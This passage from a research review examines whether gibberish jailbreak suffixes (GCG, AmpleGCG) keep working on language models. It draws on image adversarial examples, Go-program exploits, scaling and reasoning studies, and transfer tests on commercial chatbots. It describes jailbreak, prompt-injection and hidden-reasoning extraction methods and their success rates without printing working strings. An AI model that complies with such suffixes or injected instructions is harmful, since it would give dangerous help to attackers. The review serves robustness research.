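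For language models, the human evidence is mostly relevant to the claim that a working attack string always exists. If a few adversarial inputs can mislead even people, a model could be vulnerable to some without being badly built. But the evidence is about pictures and does not show that gibberish text can sway a reader.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting text to follow the same course can be set out in four steps:

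1. Image classifiers and language models are the same kind of system, namely large neural networks trained with gradients.
2. Attackers find harmful inputs for both by the same kind of search.
3. More than a decade of work on images has produced no cure.
4. Language models will therefore probably remain vulnerable for a long time too.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that if nobody can secure a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten categories, securing much larger general-purpose models may be impractical or even impossible.

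The record supports the third step, provided that "no cure" doesn't mean "no progress". A rise from 44% to 74% in six years would matter to a defender whose attackers give up easily. The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that whatever prevented a cure for images is also present in text. That assumption is easier to judge after examining the other two steps.

### Similar networks, different inputs

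A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels, while a chatbot writes open-ended text and has learned from a large part of the internet. One could reasonably hope that this knowledge makes a language model harder to fool.

Language models had little protection, at least in 2023, against attackers who could make small, continuous changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues found this with changes to images, and Zou and colleagues with changes to the vectors that represent tokens. Both results concern small models that are now old. They suggest that the language models of that time had much the same weakness as image classifiers, and that the difficulty of searching through text was their main protection against text attacks.

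### A much poorer search

An attack on a 32×32 colour image can adjust all 3,072 pixel values at every step, following a reliable gradient. GCG, which attacks language models, changes one token per step, and its gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help.

Automated searches did better than people at attacking image models and consistently found the worst cases, but the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. Rando and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between the two fields. The experts use personas, long conversations and persuasion, and nobody knows how to express such tactics as a loss that a program could minimise.

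The lack of a good search method for attack strings weakens the argument from vision in one respect. Image attacks persisted while attackers had a reliable method that needed little compute, which attackers on text have never had.

But defenders need a good search too, because in Madry and colleagues' formula the developer can only train against the worst δ that someone has found. Adversarial training therefore starts from a worse position on text than it did on images, where it left a quarter of the pictures unprotected. Testing is also harder, because the discreteness of text hides adversarial inputs from a gradient search, much as the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated did, though text was not designed to do this. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than a failed PGD attack is for a classifier.

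### No natural limit on the attacker

The 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel is a proxy for the requirement that an attack leave the correct label unchanged. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be correct. Resisting such small changes was never enough to make a classifier secure, but it was a minimum requirement that everyone could measure.

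A change to a text can't be invisible the way a small change to an image can. Refusals don't need a limit on the size of changes either, because a chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever else the message contains. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers therefore lack a natural way to compare defences. Without a limit, certified defences also lose their basis, because their proofs cover only a bounded set of changes.

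The same difference can help the defender in three ways that are easy to miss.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that no image classifier could get a perfect score on the test, because a faint change can make a picture of a horse stop looking like a horse. This limit has no obvious counterpart for gibberish suffixes. A meaningless suffix leaves a request for a bomb recipe exactly as harmful as before, so refusing every such request is at least a coherent goal.

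A chatbot can also decline to answer, whereas a classifier in the CIFAR-10 test must pick one of ten labels. Refusing strange inputs would inconvenience people who paste in code or damaged files, but probably not many others. Making a chatbot robust might therefore lower its accuracy by less than the 6 to 12 points that Bunzel measured for images.

A gibberish suffix is conspicuous, so a program or a person reading the conversation could look for it. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors of adversarial images, which is a reason for caution, because an attacker who knows about a detector can search for an input that also evades it. With text, though, this added requirement makes an already difficult search harder.

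All three advantages apply to gibberish much more than to jailbreaks in general. A well-written role-play jailbreak doesn't stand out, and a filter that blocked everything resembling one would block many innocent requests.

### Harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for language models than it was for images, partly because attacks and defences are harder to evaluate. That difficulty may matter a great deal for gibberish strings, since much of the disagreement is about whether newer models resist them.

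Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether an image classifier called a horse a deer, and researchers usually leave it to another language model. Many of these automatic judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with a program similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

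The record of attacks on image classifiers makes these problems look serious. Published defences failed repeatedly under conditions that were much easier to control, with fixed networks, a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change the image, and a clear definition of success. These failures carry over to language models better than any particular score, because they concern how people test defences rather than what kind of input a network receives. A claim that a chatbot resists suffixes deserves the same suspicion until someone who knows how the chatbot works has attacked it. Tramèr and Carlini, who led the 2020 tests, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rando, so the paper's pessimism reflects their own experience of testing defences.

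### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues also present several views that oppose their own. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy versions to real security. On this view, the 8/255 limit was always artificial, and researchers could define something similar for text, such as restricting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length.

Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when the potential harm is clear, but that scientific understanding needs small, well-defined problems. Gibberish suffixes of limited length are closer to such a problem than most jailbreaks are, because a program can generate them and researchers can fix the length, the requests and the search budget. A chatbot that withstood these suffixes could still be vulnerable to other attacks, but failure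 would be more informative, because a system that can't meet this minimum standard is unlikely to meet a harder one. Failure on faint image changes was informative for the same reason.

People who think that refusing harmful requests is easier than classifying pictures can point to methods that try to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal state, including work based on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Rando and colleagues compare these methods to detectors for adversarial images, which looked promising until someone attacked them properly, and cite studies in which attackers had already got past some of the new methods. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that every such method will fail, particularly against the weak search methods available for finding gibberish strings.

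A more practical approach is to accept that models will remain imperfect and rely on the systems around them, such as filters, monitoring and secrecy about how the safeguards work. Rando and colleagues agree that these measures have clearly protected users, but they object that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They point to earlier cases in computer security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches. Secrecy also means that an outsider who sees a commercial chatbot refuse a gibberish string cannot tell whether the model itself resisted it or a filter removed it first. Only resistance by the model itself would be evidence on whether language models are avoiding the lasting vulnerability of image classifiers.

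## Whether larger models and longer reasoning remove the weakness

Image classifiers became more robust only slowly as researchers used more computing power on them. Language models might do better, because their general abilities have grown so much with scale. Developers scale them by training larger models on more text and by letting models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. If either method raises the search effort needed to find a working string, C(M), fast enough, gibberish attacks could become impractical without anyone designing a defence against them.

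### Attacking models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, continued the 2024 work on scaling that Adam Gleave co-wrote. They ran the same attacks on ten models from the Pythia family and on others from the Qwen2.5 family. The Pythia models share a design and a training set and, in the form tested, range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. The Qwen2.5 models tested range from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

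Six of the seven tasks used classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned each model for tasks such as spotting spam, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and picking the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The seventh task measured how often an attack got the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training, to answer a harmful request.

The researchers could compare tiny models with large ones by using classifiers, because even the smallest Pythia model labelled 98% of emails correctly before any attack. The smallest Qwen chat model, by contrast, refused only 56% of the harmful requests. To measure only the failures that an attack caused, the researchers counted only texts that a model had classified correctly, or requests that it had refused, before the attack.

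All three attacks added a suffix. The first tried random tokens until something worked or the budget ran out. The second, GCG, ran a separate search for each text. The third, BEAST, works without gradients and builds a suffix one token at a time, keeping several promising versions.

### Size without safety training

Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer. Among the Qwen classifiers, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

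The trend was much clearer for harmful requests, where GCG succeeded less often with every increase in the size of the Qwen chat models. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each example of safety training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and Qwen's developers may have trained the larger models more carefully. If this explanation is right, size makes safety training more effective but gives little protection without it.

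### What more searching buys

Attackers can scale too. In nearly every combination of model and task, attack success rose smoothly as the search ran for longer. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computing power spent on the attack, the researchers' fitted lines have this form:

log₁₀[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a log₁₀ κ + b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and *a* measures how quickly those odds rise with more computing power. If *a* were 0.5, an invented figure, a hundred times more computing power would multiply the odds by ten, raising a success rate of 1% to about 9%.

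A line like this implies that searching longer always helps the attacker, though nobody knows whether real attacks would follow it far beyond the measured range. A test with one fixed compute budget can therefore be very misleading. A model that resists 99% of attacks after a short search may resist far fewer after a longer one, so Howe and colleagues want researchers to report trends as well as single scores.

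Larger models take more computing power to attack, partly because every step of the search has to run the model. The number of search steps is therefore a fairer comparison for C(M). Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps than attacks on smaller ones, but attacks on Qwen models needed about the same number whatever the model's size. Qwen is the more modern family, which suggests that size alone may not make the strings hard to find.

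### Training larger models on attacks

Adversarial training gave better results. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mix of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike the accuracy of robust image classifiers.

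Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more. They also coped somewhat better with attacks that differed from the ones in training. All the models had trained on gibberish at the end of the text. When the researchers moved it to a point 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones lost much of theirs.

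No model reliably resisted gibberish at the beginning of the text. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it was expensive, but the result fits Eddoubi and colleagues' evidence that prefixes and suffixes can work in different ways. It is also a reason for caution about the hope that larger models will remove the weakness. A larger model may generalise further from the attacks it has seen, but an attacker can choose how much a new attack differs from them.

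### Offence against defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power a developer spends on adversarial training, *D*, against the computing power an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate, *A*. Both axes are logarithmic, and each size of model has its own roughly straight line:

log A = s log D + c, which is the same as A = 10^c × D^s

If the slope *s* were 1, the attack success rate would stay at 2% whenever both sides doubled their compute. On the spam task, every line had a slope below 1, so attackers would gain if both sides kept doubling.

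For example, if the slope is 0.5, a developer who spends 100 times as much on training makes attacks only 10 times as expensive (100^0.5 = 10). To make attacks 100 times as expensive, the developer would have to spend 10,000 times as much.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think the defender could eventually win, because the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, towards the region where attacking takes more compute than defending. In another invented example, a developer uses 10¹⁵ operations to train a small model against attacks, and an attacker needs 10¹² to break it. At a slope of 0.5, raising the training to 10¹⁷ operations means the attacker needs only 10¹³. If the developer instead uses the 10¹⁷ operations on a larger model that takes 10¹⁵ to break, the defence takes 100 times as much compute as at the start and the attack takes 1,000 times as much. Further training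 of either model would still favour the attacker, but moving to the larger model favours the defender.

The researchers make this conditional on the lines continuing to shift, and they don't predict that the lines will. The plot excludes the compute used to build the larger model, which is reasonable if the developer wanted one anyway. It counts the attacker's compute for a single text, although one string that works on many requests could serve many attackers. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. But GCG needs a lot of compute to produce training examples, and a more efficient method might improve the defender's position.

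### More time to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more or fewer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's own o1-preview and o1-mini models resist attacks. They were sceptical that larger models alone would solve the problem, and cited work by Ren and colleagues in which models trained with more computing power did worse on jailbreak tests. They therefore changed only the amount of reasoning and did not train the models on the attacks.

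Many of the tests used arithmetic, where the right answer is beyond dispute. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer, for instance, 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model wrote up to 25 attacks in turn and learned from its failures.

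For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate on these tasks tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the researchers hid instructions in a web page that the model was reading. A little reasoning sometimes made attacks more successful, because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven.

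Forty human testers still found successful attacks on o1-preview at every level of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When they reused prompts that had worked at one level, the prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly doubled the effort human attackers needed, which is a real gain, but attacks remained far from impractical.

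### Where more reasoning did not help

Harmful requests were the main exception. However long the model reasoned, the attacking program usually succeeded within a few attempts, mostly by removing signs of bad intent. For example, it turned a request for help with avoiding detection into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules about what a model may answer. The automatic judge counted such answers as harmful, although the model may not have broken its policy.

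A gibberish suffix doesn't create this ambiguity, since the harmful request before it stays just as clear. Reasoning might therefore help more against suffixes than against rewording, but the study offers little direct evidence on this because none of its attacks searched for token strings the way GCG does.

The nearest equivalent was an attack that optimised vectors inside the model. With no limit on the vectors' length, it succeeded almost every time, using some vectors more than 1,000 times as long as those of real tokens. When the researchers kept the vectors to a normal length, more reasoning did reduce the success rate, but the attack still worked well with enough vectors. A search over real tokens would be much harder, but the result suggests that reasoning doesn't rule out effective inputs.

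Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One attack used a prompt to make the model reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. In other cases the model got stuck in long, useless chains of thought. Attacks succeeded more often when reasoning was unusually long for a given setting, so an attacker might try to cause this on purpose, which Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping". Developers could at least monitor replies for unusually short or long reasoning.

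### Reasoning that attackers can see

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when users can see the reasoning. They tested 12 open reasoning models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. They controlled the amount of reasoning by cutting the model off at a set number of tokens and telling it to continue if it stopped early.

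The earlier results largely held when only the final answers were counted. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B resisted went from about 35% to 75%. It also became better at protecting a secret in its system prompt. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. The attacks were mostly simple and none used optimised strings, so the results are not direct evidence about suffixes.

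The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself. One 14-billion-weight model resisted about 90% of prompt injections by this measure at 100 tokens but less than 20% at 16,000. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token carries a risk of at least *p* of being one the attacker wants to see, the chance that at least one such token appears in *L* tokens is at least:

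1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented risk of one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This bound can only rise with length, because the test counts a single bad token anywhere in the reasoning as a failure. A model may write down a secret while working out that it should keep it. How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues accept that a lapse in the reasoning is of little use to someone trying to change a model's final answer. But someone who wants a password or instructions for a bomb can read the reasoning and ignore the refusal that follows it.

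Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. In a public competition, people got each of the two o1 models to reveal its hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some newer models also use tools while they reason, so a bad step can do damage before the answer appears. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools, and one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew longer. So the benefit that Zaremba and colleagues measured holds mainly for products that show only the final answer and act only on it.

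### A condition for reasoning to help

More reasoning also did relatively little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacks on OpenAI's model still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest setting shown, down from 46%. They propose that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this view, a model can't use reasoning to follow an instruction if the attack has disrupted its ability to understand the input.

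The researchers tested this on three related models that answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a little, and the third had a lot. Each prompt contained text with the right answer, such as a statement that a football was round, and an instruction to trust the text if it seemed to conflict with the picture. The attacker altered the picture to make the model give a wrong answer, such as "cube". As a crude way of making the model do more processing, they repeated the helpful text up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed, capped at 100, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

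| Adversarial training | Smaller changes (16/255), no text | Smaller changes, text five times | Larger changes (64/255), no text | Larger changes, text five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| A lot | attack failed | attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The models that were already more robust gained more from the extra text. The model with a little adversarial training gained noticeably only when the attacker was limited to smaller changes, closer to those the model had trained on. The extra text was just a repeated sentence, which is not much like reasoning, but a test with a real reasoning model gave a similar result. Longer reasoning made that model much better at classifying attacked images only after the researchers had trained its image component against attacks.

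Greater size did not make up for the lack of this training. A model with 90 billion weights classified 27.0% of attacked pictures correctly when it answered immediately and 27.5% when it reasoned first. On the unaltered versions, reasoning improved its accuracy by five percentage points.

The hypothesis's prediction for gibberish is less clear. The individual tokens in a suffix are mostly ordinary, but their order is unlike anything in the training data, and McDonald and colleagues give no measure for deciding which matters more. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training one of two copies of a reasoning model on suffixes, then running a new search against both copies at several reasoning lengths. If the hypothesis holds for text, C(M) should rise faster with reasoning length in the trained copy.

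### GCG against a reasoning model

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and on two much smaller chat models for comparison. They used harmful requests from AdvBench and a set of harmful programming requests that GPT-4o wrote, such as one for a script that deletes a server's audit logs. The table gives attack success rates by two measures. The first counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the second counts only replies that GPT-4o judged harmful.

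| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o's judgement | Programming, GPT-4o's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The fall from 62.6% to 4.0% doesn't establish that models outgrow the weakness as they get larger, because the three models come from three different developers. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers and went through different safety training, and any of these differences could explain its lower rate. Tan and colleagues, who work at the company Hydrox AI, attribute the fall to size. They suggest that larger models make the search harder because the loss changes in more complicated ways as tokens change.

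The search may also have been poorly suited to GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers kept its budget small to save computing power, and GCG normally aims for an affirmative opening such as "Sure", whereas this model writes its reasoning first. In their attack with vectors, Zaremba and colleagues handled this by aiming for a whole chain of reasoning followed by the attacker's answer. In 2023, Vicuna looked fairly secure until attackers gave their searches a better objective, so a low score for an ordinary GCG search on a new kind of model is weak evidence that the model is secure.

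An attacker can also try more than once. The 4.0% success rate is an average over ten separate searches for each request. If each search had an independent 4% chance, an attacker who ran all ten would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are easier than others and successes would tend to cluster on those.

The higher rate on programming requests suggests that reasoning doesn't protect a model equally well against all kinds of request. Tan and colleagues think the model partly relies on judging whether its answer would be harmful, which is harder for code than for a plan to break into a network. That is a reasonable guess, and Zaremba and colleagues described a similar ambiguity. The experiment itself shows only that a search with a small budget still found some working strings on a reasoning model released two years after GCG.

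### The distance to the models of 2026

All these language models are well behind the best ones of October 2026. The largest model that Howe and colleagues attacked has 14 billion weights, about a fifth as many as the largest in its family, which they left out because of the cost. The largest model they trained on attacks has 11.6 billion. The two o1 models date from 2024. OpenAI had released successors by April 2025 and has released several more generations since.

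Companies seldom publish the size of their commercial models, so it is hard to say exactly how much larger these are than the models in Howe and colleagues' study. A model with a trillion weights would be about 70 times as large as the largest one in the study. Extrapolating that far is not unreasonable, since the study measured trends over a size range of about 1,500 to 1. But the clearest of those trends come from classifiers, and new models differ from old ones in much more than size. They reason for longer and have had different safety training, and their developers may have trained them on the attacks that researchers use as tests.

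### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs provide a different kind of evidence. They have been far better than any person for years, so they should be very hard to exploit if great ability brings robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries could only make legal moves, but during training they could also query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position.

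The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that blocked this trick and ran the same training again. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

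Both adversaries were weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman programs not used in the training, and human experts could learn it and use it without a computer.

KataGo's lookahead is somewhat like a language model's reasoning, since both use more computing power on each decision. Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the ring adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move.

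Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training, though, the adversary won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The second defence was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. That adversary did worse when KataGo looked further ahead. The third defence was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that as well.

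The new attacks were mostly variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People see little difference between these variations and defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo had learned to resist particular rings but not ring attacks in general. In the terms used for gibberish strings, the old attacks stopped working, but the search method kept finding new ones that exploited the same weakness.

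Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to favour the defender. The rules allow few moves, the programs train by playing against an opponent, and there is no obvious conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. They argue that since the defences failed in Go, nobody should expect ability and simple countermeasures to be enough elsewhere. Gleave worked on both Go studies and on the scaling experiments with language models, so the evidence comes partly from one circle of researchers. It is still strong evidence that becoming more capable does not necessarily make a system robust.

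Chatbots may not be as easy to exploit. A Go program has to move or pass even in a bizarre position, whereas a chatbot can refuse a bizarre message. KataGo also learned almost entirely from games against itself, which Tseng and colleagues suspect is why it never learned to handle rings, while a language model learns from text by many people. The Go adversaries also had a much better way to learn than a search like GCG has. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, and they improved steadily as they trained against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. The Go results would be a better guide to the future of suffix attacks if someone found a method of searching for attack text that learned as efficiently.

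## Whether the strings still work on newer models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested commercial chatbots with strings they had found on small open models. They used 388 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked. The attacks succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. They worked less often on GPT-4 than on its predecessor and rarely on Claude 2, so the weakness might already have been fading.

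### Robust models or the wrong strings

Zou and colleagues also offered a less hopeful explanation. They had found the strings mainly by searching on Vicuna, whose developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. This kind of training, called distillation, made Vicuna a partial copy of ChatGPT. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The strings may therefore have worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna resembled it, and failed on Claude 2 because nobody had searched for strings on a copy of Claude.

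The table gives attack success rates on the 388 requests. Guanaco is another open chatbot. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of four strings worked.

| Model | No string | Best string from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
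| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Neither explanation fits all of these results. The best string from Vicuna worked about equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-4 also complied with more requests without a string. Much of the gap between the two models came from a long string that Zou and colleagues made by joining three others. It worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 often failed to parse the message and replied with a request for clarification.

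Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 doesn't explain why the strings worked on PaLM-2. The success rate for PaLM-2 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The resemblance also doesn't explain why the success rate was 47.9% on Claude 1 but 2.1% on Claude 2, since Vicuna was not a copy of either. This drop is the best evidence in the table that some models really were more robust, but the model listed as Claude 1 was Claude Instant, so Claude 2 was not simply a newer version of it.

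The Claude 1 results also show that a low attack success rate does not prove a model is resistant. A tester with only the Vicuna strings would have measured 2.6% and concluded that the model was nearly immune, but adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate to 37.6% on the same model.

Zou and colleagues said that the ultimate test of the distillation hypothesis would be to build copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether attacks on the originals improved. They ran a similar test, in which strings from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on commercial models than strings from the other models they searched. But that average covers several chatbots, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning on Claude's outputs improved attacks on Claude itself.

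A search can also fit a string too closely to the open models it uses. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the string kept improving on the open models. Some of the strings also contained readable fragments, such as a request to restate the first sentence starting with "Sure", which could work on any model that follows instructions. These fragments can't fully explain the strings' success, though, because a plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" succeeded on at most 13.1% of requests to any of the five chatbots.

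### How the target was trained

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more thoroughly on 13 open models. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, with three runs for each. To measure the effect of a string, they subtracted the harmful answers that a model gave anyway:

effect = share of harmful answers with the string − share without it

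With negative values set to zero, the strings had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the Starling models was zero.

The developers of these three resistant models used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two or more possible answers. Most of the other models learned only by imitating example answers, and strings transferred to many of them. Exceptions included OpenChat-3.5-7B, which resisted the strings without preference optimisation for safety.

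Strings found on the resistant models did not transfer reliably either. Those from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Even strings found by searching on the 13B model itself raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

This last result is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meade and colleagues' direct attacks on that model were also weak on average. The two teams used different requests and ways of judging harm. Results also varied a lot from run to run, and some searches found nothing useful within the 24-hour limit. Meade and colleagues explicitly did not rule out that transferable strings exist for these models.

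They also made a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning the version without safety training on the chat model's answers. With no attack, the copy looked almost as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0% for the original and 12% for Vicuna. But GCG reached a high success rate on the copy within its first few steps, while the original took much longer and was harder to break.

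The copy had learned to refuse without becoming robust. This weakens the distillation hypothesis a little, because a string found on a copy may exploit a weakness that the original doesn't have. The hypothesis could still hold, since it only requires that the copy and the original share some weaknesses.

Preference optimisation may not be the only reason some models resist the strings. One of the weaker models learned to refuse from only a few hundred safety examples, and Meta and Google probably used far more for Llama-2 and Gemma. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same safety data, one with each method.

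Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these results little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models or put filters around them. The journal version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), replaces "not universal" with "not consistently transferable", which is the claim their experiments support best.

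### Two hundred strings for each request

Results look less reassuring when attackers try many strings. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write gibberish suffixes. To attack commercial models, they trained it on suffixes that had each broken four Vicuna and Guanaco models. It could then produce new suffixes in seconds, without another search.

The test paired each of 50 harmful requests with 200 suffixes. A request counted as broken if at least one suffix drew an answer that two automatic judges both rated harmful. The table compares the results with those for an earlier version of the generator and for ordinary GCG strings. The GCG figures come from earlier work with a more lenient judge, so they may be too high.

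| Model | Ordinary GCG | Earlier generator, 200 suffixes | AmpleGCG-Plus, 200 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12% | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | not given | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not given | 16% | 18% |

The generator's suffixes came from the same kind of search on the same open models as the ordinary GCG strings, yet they worked on nearly every request to GPT-3.5 and 12% of requests to GPT-4. Adding the words "Sure, here is" after the suffix raised the GPT-4 figure to 22%. A tester who tried only the ordinary strings would have concluded that GPT-4 was immune and GPT-3.5 nearly immune.

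Success on 18% of requests after 200 tries still means that a single suffix rarely works. Suppose that every suffix has the same independent chance *q* of working on any request. Then:

1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰ = 0.18

This gives a *q* of about 0.001, or one success in a thousand tries, though the successes were probably concentrated on the easier requests. The strings still worked on GPT-4o, but much less often than they had on the chatbots of early 2023.

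Kumar and colleagues conclude that gibberish suffixes remain a persistent vulnerability of GPT models. That was fair for the models of 2024, but their test was too small to show a trend. The 18% for GPT-4o comes from nine of 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. GPT-4o could therefore be either more or less robust than GPT-4.

Their results don't settle the distillation question either. GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the easiest target, but its line of models was both the oldest in the test and the one whose outputs Vicuna had learned from.

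### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why some strings transfer and others don't. On each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, they used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests.

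They built on the refusal direction *r* that Arditi and colleagues had described. Let *a* be the model's internal vector at the end of a request, and let *a′* be the vector after someone adds a suffix. The suffix's push away from refusal is:

push = a · r − a′ · r

For example, if a · r is 5 without the suffix and 1 with it, the push is 4. Ball and colleagues also measured how far the suffix moved the vector in other directions, and how strongly the vector for the request alone pointed towards refusal.

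The push was the best predictor of success overall. With the push as the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. When the researchers combined the measures, the push was still the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position mattered more. A suffix's success on a new request depended only weakly on how similar in meaning that request was to the original.

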